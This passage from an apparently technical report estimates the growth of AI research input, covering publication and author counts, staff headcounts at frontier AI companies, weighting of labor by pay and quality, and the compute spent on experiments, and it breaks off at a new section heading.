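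Relabeling can inflate the count, because authors who add "AI" to their abstracts, or use a neural network for one step of an analysis, can enter it without changing what they study. One sign of this is that AI publications rise quickly while the total for computer science hardly changes. An analyst can also check what newly counted authors published before, and read a random sample of papers from the first and last years. The analyst shouldn't remove every newcomer from another field, because someone who actually moved from databases to training methods has added to AI research.

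Longer author lists are easier to detect, because OpenAlex records every name. If authors per paper rise, the author and paper counts will diverge unless papers per author rise as well. It is harder to decide which count to trust. If teams are growing because experiments are getting larger, the author count is the better guide. If teams are adding people who contribute little, the author count overstates the growth in research.

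Indexing delays make the paper count for the newest year too low. An analyst can distinguish this from a real decline by repeating the search some months later, when the drop will have disappeared. OpenAlex lets users filter records by the date it created them as well as by publication date, so an analyst can see how many of last year's papers were added late. The simplest precaution is to leave out the most recent year or two.

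AI writing tools let researchers turn the same results into more papers. This would raise the number of papers per author after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it distorts a paper count more than an author count. But an AI system may also have run the experiments or analyzed the data, in which case the additional papers reflect real research that an author count misses.

### Papers as output

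Papers are also a product of research, and Douglas and Verstyuk put papers and patents on the output side of their model. Both doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. Ho and Whitfill use papers as an input in their estimates, so the same increase in publications would count as more progress in one study and more effort in the other.

Using a research output, such as papers, to measure input can hide the effect that r is supposed to measure. If new ideas become harder to find, researchers need more time for each publishable result. The number of papers then grows more slowly than effort, and the estimate of r is too high, as in the last row of the table. An author count largely avoids this error, because a researcher who spends a year on one paper still counts as one person.

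Success attracts researchers, which is a problem for both counts. When someone discovers a much more efficient method, others apply it, test it and write about it. The numbers of publications and authors then rise because efficiency has improved, and it is impossible to tell from growth rates alone whether the research caused the improvement or followed it. Timing provides some evidence, because if a count rises mainly after large efficiency gains, much of the increase is probably a response to them.

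## Counting research staff at AI companies

Paper counts miss many of the people who build frontier models because their employers keep much of the work secret. An analyst can count employees instead. Several companies' headcounts are public, but they usually include all employees, so estimating research staff also requires an estimate of the share who do research.

### Where headcounts come from

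The most reliable staff totals come from documents that carry legal penalties for false statements. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) cites the filing as showing about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the same September total. Neither article breaks the total down by job function.

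Annual accounts are also dependable, but they cover few companies. Whitfill and Wu found usable staff spending in DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and in OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit. Some accounts give the average number of staff over the year, while a prospectus gives the number on one day. A company that grows at a constant percentage rate from 1,000 to 3,000 people in a year averages about 1,800, so an analyst who uses the average for one year and a year-end count for the next overstates the company's growth.

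Executives sometimes mention staff numbers in public, and journalists get others from insiders. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 people during 2023, OpenAI from 375 in February to 770, and the smaller developer Cohere from 150 to 275. These figures are timely but rarely come with a definition of who counts as staff.

Epoch AI collects such statements and reports in its free database, *AI companies*, and rates each one "Confident" or "Likely". It aims to count full-time, permanent staff and leave out part-time data contractors, though its sources do not all measure staff in the same way. The staff table has only 51 records for all companies and years, including one of 52 people at OpenAI in 2016. Epoch AI notes in its work on revenue per employee that staff numbers become public less often than revenue.

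Commercial databases such as PitchBook, which covers private companies, publish headcounts more often but without explaining how they obtain them. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* finds that headcounts from market research firms are often higher than those in the press, and the reason is unknown. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers for his company. Either kind of source can give a usable growth rate if its error stays constant. But if market research figures are 30 percent too high, a three-year series that starts with press figures and ends with market research figures adds about 9 percent a year to measured growth.

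LinkedIn profiles include job titles and career histories, so an analyst can reconstruct who worked at a company in earlier years and what they did. However, some employees have no profile, some contractors list the client as their employer, and people who leave may not update their profiles for months. LinkedIn is also a poor source for DeepSeek's staff, because few people in China use it.

Author lists in model reports name people who worked on a particular system. DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 lists research and engineering staff separately from data annotators and business staff. Companies differ in how generously they credit people, and a list can grow because a company changed its crediting policy. Author lists also omit people whose projects failed or have not yet led to a released model, although their work is research input too.

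### The newest figures

Anthropic's filing gives the firmest recent count for a frontier AI company, at 5,300 employees. For OpenAI, *Trends in economic inputs to AI* projects 7,400 employees in 2027, with growth of 1.7 times a year, which implies about 4,400 in 2026. The same calculation gives about 4,700 for Anthropic in 2026. That is reasonably close to the count in its filing, but it only weakly supports the OpenAI estimate.

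There is less evidence for the other companies. Meta and Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent company, report their total headcounts, which are a poor guide to the size of their AI divisions. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which had 22,000 employees when it went public in June 2026, according to *Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Most of them presumably work on rockets and satellites. DeepSeek is private, and Whitfill and Wu's headcounts for it cover only 2023 and 2024.

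Assuming that staff grow in line with revenue is not a reliable way to fill these gaps, because revenue can grow faster. By thezvi's figures, Anthropic's revenue over the previous year was $6.6 million per employee in September 2026. The figure for 2025 was at most $4.9 million, based on revenue of $4.6 billion and assuming that staff never fell below the 940 it had at the start of that year.

### How fast total staff have grown

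The table compares published growth estimates. Its last column shows r if software efficiency triples every year and labor is the only research input.

| Companies and years | Source | Yearly growth | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues | ×2 to ×3 | 0.69–1.10 | 1.58–1.00 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2022–2024 | Whitfill and Wu | ×2 to ×3 | 0.69–1.10 | 1.58–1.00 |
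| OpenAI, 2022–2025 | Ho and Whitfill | ×2.3 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| OpenAI, Epoch AI data | *Trends in economic inputs to AI* | ×1.7 | 0.53 | 2.07 |
| Anthropic, Epoch AI data | *Trends in economic inputs to AI* | ×3 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026 | IBTimes UK, from the filing | ×2.7 | 0.99 | 1.11 |

The two estimates for OpenAI give very different values of r. Part of the gap may come from the choice of years. Pasricha's figures show OpenAI's staff doubling during 2023, so a series that includes that year will grow faster than one that starts later.

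Anthropic's staff growth has slowed slightly, from about 3.5-fold in 2023 to about 3.1-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold a year since then. Over the whole period, its staff grew from 85 people to 5,300, an average of 3.0-fold a year. These figures include all staff, so they don't show how quickly Anthropic added researchers.

### The assumption of a constant research share

Whitfill and Wu built the most detailed published series, with 27 yearly observations across four companies. PitchBook gave them a headcount roughly once a year for each company but didn't separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff. They assumed that the ratio between the two groups stayed constant within each company. The ratio can differ between companies because their statistical model gives each company its own constant.

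That is hard to believe of OpenAI, which was a small nonprofit laboratory in 2016, when the series begins, and was selling ChatGPT to a mass market by 2024.

Suppose a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people in a year while the share who do research falls from 60 to 40 percent. Total staff triple, but the number of researchers only doubles, from 600 to 1,200. If software efficiency also triples that year, r is 1.00 when calculated from total staff and 1.58 when calculated from researchers.

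The same shift would change the estimate from Anthropic's real headcounts. If research staff made up 60 percent of its 940 people at the end of 2024 and 40 percent of its 5,300 in September 2026, their number grew 2.1-fold a year rather than 2.7-fold, and r would be 1.45 rather than 1.11. Those two shares are hypothetical, but hiring has moved in that direction. Epoch AI found from job postings that, over about a year, sales and related work rose from 17 to 31 percent of open roles at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 percent at OpenAI. Research could have kept its share of Anthropic's openings only if there was a fall in the share for other non-sales work, such as support or operations.

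Errors in the total headcount also bias Whitfill and Wu's estimate of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute replaces labor. They divide research compute by headcount to get compute per worker and, for the years with company accounts, divide staff spending by headcount to get the average wage. If PitchBook's figure is 20 percent too high in one year, both results are too low. Random errors of this kind move the estimated elasticity toward 1, whatever its true value.

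### Estimating the research share

An outsider can replace the constant share with an estimate for each year:

1. Sort job titles into research, other work and mixed roles, using the boundary already chosen for research input. OpenAI and Anthropic call many researchers and engineers alike "member of technical staff", so that title needs a closer look at what each person does.
2. Classify a random sample of employee profiles for the first year. Include people who have since left, or the sample will favor jobs with low turnover.
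3. Use job postings to estimate the research share of new hires. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, last updated on 25 November 2026. Count each listing once, however long it stays open.
4. Carry the number forward. Researchers at the end of the year equal those at the start, minus those who left, plus those who joined.
5. Compare the result with author lists. If a model report credits 900 of the company's researchers and the estimate is 600, the estimate is too low.
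6. Add up the sizes of any research teams that the company has disclosed, without counting the same people twice. The sum is a minimum for the total.
7. Classify a new sample of profiles for the final year. If it disagrees with the number carried forward, report the growth rate from each.

Step 3 is the weakest. Epoch AI warns that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none, and that a team with 20 openings could be large or not yet exist.

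Suppose the same company starts the year with 1,000 employees, 600 of them researchers. During the year, 10 percent of the researchers and 10 percent of the other staff leave. The company hires 2,100 people, which brings it to 3,000 employees, and 30 percent of its job listings are for research jobs. Software efficiency again triples.

| Hires per research listing, compared with other listings | Research hires | Researchers at year end | Research share | Growth in researchers | r |
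|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many | 371 | 911 | 30% | ×1.5 | 2.6 |
| The same | 630 | 1,170 | 39% | ×2.0 | 1.6 |
| Twice as many | 969 | 1,509 | 50% | ×2.5 | 1.2 |

The postings are the same in all three cases, but r varies by more than a factor of two. Postings are therefore better for detecting a change in the research share than for measuring it, and the second sample of profiles is worth the effort.

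The departure rate of 10 percent is plausible for Anthropic. According to *#2 AI Labs*, a forum post that quotes a report on the AI job market, 80 percent of new employees at Anthropic were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind and 67 percent at OpenAI. Those figures imply annual losses of about 11, 12 and 18 percent. If researchers leave at a different rate from sales staff, the calculation needs a separate rate for each.

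### Contractors, mergers and moves between companies

Companies outsource different tasks, so equal headcounts can represent different amounts of labor. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees and 1,000 contractors who write and check training data. If it gives 500 of the contractors permanent jobs, its headcount rises by 25 percent although the same people are doing the same work. Counting data workers separately, whether they are employees or contractors, avoids this jump. When contractor numbers are unavailable, an analyst can at least look for sudden increases in annotation and evaluation jobs.

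Mergers cause similar jumps. Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in 2023, in the middle of the period that many estimates cover. If DeepMind had employed 1,500 people and Google Brain 1,000, a series that switched from DeepMind to the merged division would show a false increase of 67 percent. Counting both groups in the earlier years avoids this error.

Google DeepMind's headcount is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. Epoch AI points out that many OpenAI employees work in support roles whose counterparts at Google may belong to other divisions, while some of Google's AI researchers may work outside Google DeepMind. If this difference stays constant, it doesn't affect measured headcount growth at either company. But if Google moves a product team into Google DeepMind, the headcount rises without any new research.

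Moves between companies change each company's count but not the industry total. According to *#2 AI Labs*, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic's growth therefore overstates growth in the combined workforce. By Pasricha's figures, Anthropic's staff grew 3.5-fold in 2023, while the combined staff of Anthropic and OpenAI grew 2.3-fold, from 460 to 1,070.

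Some researchers spend time out of the workforce between jobs. The forecasting company FutureSearch expects non-compete periods of 6 to 12 months to slow hiring at new AI laboratories. A researcher waiting out such a period should not be counted at either company, even if her profile already lists the new one. FutureSearch also notes that Reflection AI, a newer developer, has about 320 employees but few identifiable senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A headcount gives all 320 equal weight, which is one reason to weight staff by pay or experience instead.

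### Part-time research and new hires

Many engineers divide their time between research and products, so the best unit is the full-time equivalent, which counts an engineer who spends half her time on research as 0.5. Suppose a company grows from 500 full-time researchers and 500 engineers to 1,000 researchers and 2,000 engineers. If the engineers still spend half their time on research, research labor rises from 750 to 2,000 full-time equivalents, a factor of 2.7. If their research time falls from a half to a quarter as the product grows, research labor only doubles. Headcounts by job title would be the same in both cases. The company could ask its engineers how they spend their time, but an outsider can only estimate research labor under a range of assumed fractions.

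New employees also need time to learn a company's code and tools, and experienced colleagues spend time teaching them. A simple correction is to count only people who joined at least six months ago. At a company that triples its staff every year, this excludes 42 percent of employees. That fraction stays the same while growth is steady, so the correction does not change r.

Counting only employees who have been at a company for at least six months changes the estimate of r when hiring speeds up or slows down. Suppose a company has been tripling its staff every year, then grows from 1,000 people to 2,000 the next year. Ignoring departures, 577 employees have been there for at least six months at the start of that year, and 1,414 have by the end. Productive staff have grown 2.4-fold, while headcount has only doubled. If software efficiency triples that year, r is 1.23 with the correction and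 1.58 without it. The six-month delay is a guess, so an analyst should repeat the calculation with other delays, such as three months and a year.

### What companies could disclose

Existing rules do not require companies to report the staff data needed to measure research input. US rules require a listed company to disclose its number of employees when that is material, but not a breakdown by function. British law requires larger companies to report average staff numbers by category, but lets directors choose the categories. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to break down staff numbers by seniority and between researchers and engineers, so that economists can treat these groups as separate inputs.

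A useful disclosure would be a short table showing, on the same date each year, the number of full-time equivalents in pretraining, later-stage training, data, research infrastructure, safety, product engineering and all other work. The table would divide each group into two or three levels of seniority and show joiners, leavers and contractors separately. The company would also need to revise earlier years whenever it reorganized its teams, because otherwise a transfer between departments would look like hiring.

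Companies may object that competitors could infer their plans from such a table. To reduce that risk, companies could publish it a year late or merge the research categories into one. They could also publish only an index of research staff, with the first year set to 100, instead of the actual number, because r depends on how fast the staff grows, not on its size.

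## Weighting labor by pay and by quality

A headcount gives a new graduate the same weight as the inventor of a widely used training method. Weighting by pay can distinguish between them, but only if companies pay more to people who contribute more.

Analysts use pay in two ways. They can weight each person by it, so that a researcher who earns $900,000 counts as three who earn $300,000. Or, when they know only a total amount of research spending, they can divide it by a wage to recover a number of people. A payroll of $600 million at an average of $300,000 implies 2,000 researchers. The same identity lies behind both:

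payroll = number of researchers × average quality × price of quality

A researcher's quality is how much research they contribute relative to a fixed reference researcher, and the price is what that reference researcher would earn in a given year. Research input is the number of researchers times their average quality, while average pay is average quality times the price. When average pay rises, an analyst therefore has to decide whether quality rose or only the price did.

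Suppose headcount doubles in a year, mean pay rises by half, and software efficiency triples. The payroll also triples.

| Reason for the rise in mean pay | Growth of research input | r |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity alone | ×2.00 | 1.58 |
| Half scarcity, half quality | ×2.45 | 1.23 |
| Quality alone | ×3.00 | 1.00 |
| Scarcity, while average quality falls by 20 percent | ×1.60 | 2.34 |

The first and third rows come from the same headcount and payroll. The last row shows that a plain headcount is not always the low estimate, because a company in a hurry may pay more for people less able than its current staff.

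### Dividing research spending by a wage

The best-known use of wage deflation is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which estimates that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by a wage, rather than by counting people.

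For the whole United States economy, the spending is gross domestic investment in intellectual property products, a line in the national accounts that covers research and development, software and artistic works. The wage is the average nominal earnings of men with at least four years of college. Dividing the spending by the wage gives what the economists call the effective number of researchers. If spending doubles while the wage rises by half, the effective number rises by a third.

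Deflating research spending by wages gives slower input growth than deflating it by consumer prices, because wages usually rise faster than prices. Growth theory also offers a justification for using wages. Suppose an economy of 100 million workers produces $200,000 per worker and spends 2 percent of its output on research. Dividing that spending, $400 billion, by output per worker gives 2 million, which is 2 percent of the workforce. The result can be treated as a number of people even if some of the money was spent on equipment.

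The main known bias comes from changes in the quality of graduates. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) accepts that as more people attend college, the average graduate may become less talented. Average earnings would then rise more slowly than the pay of a graduate of constant quality, so the deflator would grow too slowly and research input would appear to grow too fast.

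They tested this by making the wage used as the deflator grow one percentage point a year faster. Research productivity in the whole economy then fell by 4.1 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, with a beta of 2.5. Using GDP per person as the deflator gave 4.4 percent and 2.6. They call these results broadly similar to the originals, since research productivity still falls steeply. The adjustment matters more for r. Adding a point to the deflator's growth takes a point off input growth, so the original decline must have been about 5.1 percent a year, which corresponds to a beta of 3.1. With lambda set at 1, r is 1/beta, so the adjustment raises r from 0.32 to 0.40. Whether the deflated series explains productivity growth at all is a separate statistical question.

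At frontier AI companies, where staff numbers double or triple each year, one percentage point hardly matters. A deflator that has little to do with AI pay can cause a larger error. In the example above, suppose graduates in general got a 4 percent raise. Dividing the tripled AI payroll by the growth in their earnings makes research input grow 2.9-fold and gives an r of 1.04. This counts nearly all of the premium for AI staff as quality, even if it was entirely due to scarcity.

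Wage deflation also requires that most of the spending be on wages. AI research budgets include large compute costs, and the price of compute changes differently from wages, so deflating compute and labor together requires a separate method.

### Are later researchers less able?

In their slides for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and Van Reenen claim a second advantage for wage deflation. Because better researchers earn more, each adds to total spending in proportion to ability, so dividing that spending by a wage should measure "efficiency units" of research labor rather than just headcount.

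*Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) shows that dividing research spending by a wage adjusts for researchers' quality only if that wage is the price of a unit of ability. Suppose 100 researchers of ability 1 earn $100,000 each. Later there are 200, with an average ability of 0.75, and a unit of ability still costs $100,000. Average pay is now $75,000 and total spending is $15 million. Dividing spending by average pay gives 200, the headcount, while dividing it by the price of a unit of ability gives the correct quality-adjusted total of 150. An analyst can't work out that price from average pay without already knowing the researchers' average ability.

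The cancellation need not be exact for the Bloom series, because the series uses the earnings of all college graduates as a stand-in for researchers' pay, but in practice it comes close. The 2019 appendix reports that the deflated series is very similar to a direct count of full-time-equivalent researchers in the United States, and Ekerdt and Wu find it consistent with their own count in the 2026 supplement to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. The series therefore appears to measure the number of researchers, with little correction for their quality.

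Ekerdt and Wu argue that the average quality of researchers has fallen substantially. They define researchers as college graduates in science and engineering occupations whose main activity is research or development. Between 1960 and 2017, the number of these researchers rose about sixfold, and their share of the US labor force grew from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. If the most able people tend to choose research first, an expansion that large must draw in less able people.

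Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from earnings because nobody observes it directly. Earnings among researchers have become more dispersed, as one would expect if the sector had taken in weaker recruits alongside strong ones. Researchers who leave for other work also earned less than those who stay, which suggests that people close to leaving research are less able than the average researcher. Using these facts in a model of who attends college and who then chooses research, they estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent. Nearly all of the fall came from the growth of college education. The share of graduates who do research declined, which by itself slightly raised researchers' average ability.

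If the number of researchers rises sixfold and their average ability falls by 49 percent, research input rises about threefold. The fall in ability is equivalent to 1.2 percent a year, close to the one-point adjustment that Bloom and colleagues called coarse. On Ekerdt and Wu's estimates, accounting for this decline raises the long-run growth rate that standard models predict by a factor of 1.85. Long-run growth in those models is proportional to r, so r rises by the same factor. The most recent abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, with data up to 2021, reports that ability fell by half.

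The 2026 supplement adds supporting evidence that does not rely on earnings data. It compares aptitude test scores for two generations of Americans, one surveyed from 1979 and the other from 1997. The scores of those who became scientists and engineers were lower and more spread out in the later generation, while the scores of other workers showed no such change. The supplement also finds that inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 42 percent fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors. Ekerdt and Wu warn that lower experience could explain some of this gap, because the data do not cleanly separate ability from experience.

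Patent counts show the opposite trend. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study of US firms over 45 years, which finds that patents per unit of research input have been rising. Both results can hold if firms patent more readily and the average patent matters less. In that case, a measure of researcher quality based on patent counts would show an improvement, while one based on citations would show a decline.

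Falling researcher ability is easy to confuse with a lambda below 1. A low lambda applies even if every newcomer is as good as the existing staff. The fall in ability depends on the share of the workforce that research has to draw in, and it stops once that share stabilizes. Estimating lambda from headcount mixes the two effects, so an analyst who adjusts input for quality should not reuse that estimate.

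The 49 percent figure doesn't apply to frontier AI companies because it describes an entire country's researchers over almost six decades, and its main cause was mass higher education. AI companies select from people who are already scientists and engineers, and higher pay may attract some of the best from other fields. A fall in average quality is still plausible when staff numbers triple in a year. If headcount doubles and average quality falls by 10 percent, research input grows 1.8-fold. If efficiency triples over the same period, r is 1.87, compared with 1.58 if quality had stayed constant.

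### A dollar input built from a guess

Some models of AI progress measure research input directly in dollars. For example, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI automation would affect the economy, needs a figure for worldwide spending on improving AI software at the start of 2025.

The figure starts from a count of about 20,000 distinct authors of machine-learning papers in 2019. From this, *GATE*'s documentation assumes that there are now 50,000 AI researchers and multiplies that number by pay of about $100,000 each. The heading above this calculation gives the result as $10 billion a year, but the product is $5 billion. Both the default in the parameter table and the formula that sets the model's scaling constant use $5 billion, so the $10 billion appears to be an error in the heading.

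Correcting the starting level of input would not change r, because the scaling constant adjusts to compensate. It would change how much an additional billion dollars achieves. Doubling the input costs another $5 billion a year if it starts at $5 billion, but $10 billion if it starts at $10 billion. *GATE* allows for an error of up to five times in either direction, from $1 billion to $25 billion. This wide range is sensible because the number of researchers is a guess and $100,000 can only be a rough worldwide average for pay, well below what frontier companies pay senior staff.

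*GATE*'s conversion of dollars into labor affects the results much more. Erdil and colleagues point out that a large increase in research spending can drive up the price of researchers. *GATE* assumes that labor input rises by 0.35 percent for each 1 percent of additional spending, so doubling the budget buys only 27 percent more labor.

This makes r depend on whether research input is measured in labor or dollars. For labor, the model uses a lambda of 0.4 and a beta of 0.32 from earlier estimates, so r is 1.25. For dollars, lambda is 0.4 × 0.35, or 0.14, and r is 0.44. Both values describe the same technology, but an r measured in one unit should never be applied to growth in the other. The 0.35 is uncertain. Over the range that *GATE* considers, from 0.25 to 1, the r for dollars would run from 0.31 to 1.25 with beta held fixed.

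### Sources of AI pay data

A better deflator for AI research would track what AI companies pay for the same kind of work each year. Each available record covers a different part of pay.

| Source | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's annual accounts | Total spending on staff | Includes staff who do no research |
| OpenAI's nonprofit statements | Total spending on staff | Cover only the company's early years |
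| US visa records | The wage an employer offers a foreign worker | Leave out stock |
| levels.fyi and Glassdoor | Pay that employees report themselves | Employees choose whether to report |
| Job postings | A salary range for new hires | Leave out stock and the final offer |
| Reported stock awards and individual offers | Pay of a few prominent people | Unrepresentative, often unconfirmed |

Whitfill and Wu combined most of these into a yearly wage series for their four companies. Where they had company accounts, they divided staff spending by headcount. For the remaining years at DeepMind and OpenAI, and for all years at Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated the salary of a research scientist (a "level III" employee) from job postings, visa records, employee reports, news stories and BOSS Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment site. They then assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total compensation,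 so a salary of $300,000 implies total compensation of $750,000.

The choice between salary and total compensation makes no difference to measured growth as long as the ratio between them stays constant. If the ratio changes, the error can be large. Suppose salary falls from 50 to 30 percent of total compensation over three years because companies pay more in stock. Total compensation then grows 19 percent a year faster than salary, and a series that assumes salary is always 40 percent of compensation misses all of that extra growth.

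A constant ratio can still introduce errors when a company's series changes source. OpenAI's wages come from accounts up to 2018 and from estimated salaries afterwards. If the true salary share was 30 percent throughout, dividing by 40 percent makes the later wages a quarter too low, and the series shows a false pay cut in 2019. The series also switches from the average employee's pay to a research scientist's, which is probably higher, so the two errors may partly offset each other. An analyst can check for such errors by estimating pay both ways for a year that has accounts.

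Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of how easily compute replaces labor was 2.58 for all four companies and 2.30 when they used only DeepMind's 11 observations, which have the best wage data. This partial check suggests that the imputed wages don't drive the result. However, neither estimate adjusts labor for quality. Hiring better people raises average pay, and it also raises compute per head if compute keeps pace with the true quantity of labor. This pushes the estimate toward 1, as errors in the headcount do.

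The individual offers that made headlines in 2025 and 2026, as AI companies competed for well-known researchers, are a poor basis for a wage series. If a company has 1,000 researchers earning $1 million a year each, and ten of them receive new contracts worth $25 million a year, mean pay rises by 24 percent while the median does not change. Dividing the new payroll by the new mean correctly gives 1,000 people, but dividing it by the median gives 1,240.

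Median pay is nevertheless the better guide to what a typical researcher costs. Using it means handling the few exceptional contracts separately and applying the median only to everyone else's payroll.

### Whether pay matches contribution

Weighting labor by pay relies on the textbook result that a worker in a competitive market earns the value of what she adds. Even where this holds, her pay reflects her value to the employer, which is not the same as how much she raises software efficiency.

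Pay diverges from the quality of labor most visibly in bidding wars. If two companies compete for the same 100 researchers until their pay doubles, labor measured by payroll also doubles, although the same people are doing the same work. A bidding war limited to famous researchers also distorts the weights within a single year, because it raises their pay relative to that of colleagues whose contributions may be nearly as large.

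Stock creates a different error because its value changes after the company awards it. Suppose two equally able researchers each receive shares worth $1 million a year when they join, one when the company is worth $20 billion and the other when it is worth $100 billion. By the time the second joins, the first researcher's shares are worth $5 million a year, so weighting by current value counts her five times as much as her colleague. Valuing each award on the day it was granted removes the difference. US accounting rules generally use grant-day values for employee shares, so company accounts are more reliable here than employees' reports of what their shares are worth today.

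A company may also pay for what someone already knows. A researcher who has seen a rival's training methods is valuable on her first day, but much of that value comes from transferring existing knowledge rather than doing new research. The company may even be paying her partly to deprive a competitor of her work. That part of her pay doesn't correspond to any research in a total across all companies.

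All of these make pay overstate contribution, but pay can also understate it. *Robinson Meets Roy*, by Wu, Mark Bils and Baris Kaymak, argues that employers can most heavily underpay workers who are especially well suited to their firm, because outside offers are less attractive to those workers. Brazilian employment records support this, with the strongest effect among high earners within a firm and workers at high-paying firms. The same could apply to a researcher whose skills are worth most on one company's systems. Other researchers accept lower pay because they believe in an employer's aims, and weighting by pay would understate their productivity.

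The premise is therefore more reliable for broad groups than for individuals, and for differences within one year than for changes over time. A threefold pay gap between senior and junior researchers is reasonable evidence that the senior ones contribute more, but a 50 percent rise in everyone's pay during a hiring race is weak evidence that everyone has become 50 percent better.

### Fixed weights by grade

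Pay is best suited to comparing grades of staff within the same year, and fixed wage weights use it only for that. The analyst sorts staff into grades, takes the relative pay of each grade from a single year, and keeps those weights for the whole period. A shift toward more senior staff then raises measured input, but a general rise in pay does not.

Suppose a company starts with 800 junior researchers who earn $400,000 each and 200 senior researchers who earn $1.2 million each. A year later, it has 1,700 juniors earning $500,000 and 300 seniors earning $2.4 million, and software efficiency has tripled.

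| Measure | First year | Second year | Growth | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 | 2,000 | ×2.00 | 1.58 |
| First-year weights (a senior counts as 3 juniors) | 1,400 | 2,600 | ×1.86 | 1.77 |
| Second-year weights (a senior counts as 4.8) | 1,760 | 3,140 | ×1.78 | 1.90 |
| Payroll, not deflated | $560 million | $1,570 million | ×2.80 | 1.07 |

The share of senior staff fell from 20 to 15 percent, so the 40 percent rise in mean pay is not evidence of higher quality. Input grew more slowly than headcount with either year's weights. The choice of year makes a modest difference, and the usual compromise is the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which is 1.82 here and gives an r of 1.83.

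The method works only if each grade represents the same kind of work from year to year. If the company had promoted another 100 of its juniors without changing their work, input measured with first-year weights would double, and r would drop back to 1.58. Fixed weights also don't account for changes in quality within a grade, so they leave out the dilution that Ekerdt and Wu describe unless weaker recruits enter at lower grades.

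An analyst could look for that by borrowing their comparison of people who move. If researchers who leave for other kinds of work were earning less than colleagues in the same grade who stay, the researchers at the margin are probably below average, and further expansion is likely to lower quality.

### Citations, track records and experience

Measures of quality that do not use pay avoid bidding wars and share prices, but each has its own drift.

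Citation counts are available for anyone who publishes. Older work has had longer to collect citations, so a fair comparison needs a fixed window, such as the ten years after each patent in Ekerdt and Wu's supplement. For AI, a ten-year window is too long to assess anyone hired recently, while a short one favors fashionable topics. Citations also miss unpublished work, so a researcher's measured quality falls when they move from a university to a secretive company.

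Citations are also not independent of where people work. In *Measuring Science*, Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the first citation database, which for technical reasons covered only certain journals and years, so potential employers could see only some of a scientist's citations. The visible citations had more influence on where scientists worked than the others did, and highly cited scientists became more closely matched with leading departments. Working for a prestigious employer and being highly cited are therefore not independent signs of quality, because the employer may have used citations to choose its staff.

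Past frontier contributions are a more directly relevant measure. One could give extra weight to people who helped invent a widely adopted method or who are listed among the research staff in a frontier model's report. This would distinguish a company with many experienced model builders from one of equal size with few. However, the measure counts people only after they have succeeded, and only if someone publishes their names. As companies disclose less, newer researchers can't build a public record. A fixed list of proven people would also leave out anyone who succeeds after it is made.

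Years of experience are easier to obtain from career histories. Like the correction for new hires, weights based on time at the company change r only when hiring speeds up or slows down. The value of experience may also be changing. For example, ten years of work on older vision methods may be worth less for training language models than two years at a frontier company. Weights estimated from how pay rises with experience within a single year would reflect some of this change, but they would have the same problems as weighting by pay.

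None of these measures is good enough to replace the others. For frontier companies, weighting staff by a fixed wage for each grade gives the most defensible main estimate where the data exist, because it excludes general pay inflation and needs only a rough ranking of staff. Headcount and payroll deflated by the pay of a constant grade can serve as checks. If all three grow at similar rates, quality is probably not an important source of error. If deflated payroll grows much faster than the main estimate, the analyst should check for a few exceptional contracts or a change in how the company values stock before concluding that its researchers have improved.

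## Measuring compute spent on experiments

If an AI company gives the same 1,000 researchers twice as many chips, its research input rises, but every measure of labor stays the same. Measuring the increase requires an estimate of the compute spent on experiments, which companies rarely publish.

### Five uses of compute

An AI company's compute has five main uses:

- Serving users means running finished models for customers.
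- Final training runs produce the weights of released models.
- Experiments test ideas, usually at a smaller scale. They include failed runs and models that the company never releases.
- Data generation uses existing models to write or filter training data for new ones.
- Research inference runs AI systems that do research work themselves.

All of these except serving users make up the company's R&D compute.

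The same kind of computation can serve different purposes, so an analyst has to sort compute by purpose. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and learns from those that pass a check. Writing these answers took 87 percent of the energy used in the later-stage training specific to the larger reasoning model. A finished model does the same kind of computation when it answers a user, but here the computation is part of training.

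Whether a training run counts as a final run or an experiment can depend on a business decision. If a company finishes training a large model but never releases it, the whole run counts as an experiment.

Published training-compute figures usually count only the operations in a released model's final training run. They leave out the small tests, failed runs and abandoned models that came before it. Morrison and colleagues found the same gap in almost all the earlier reports of energy use they reviewed.

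### How much compute final runs use

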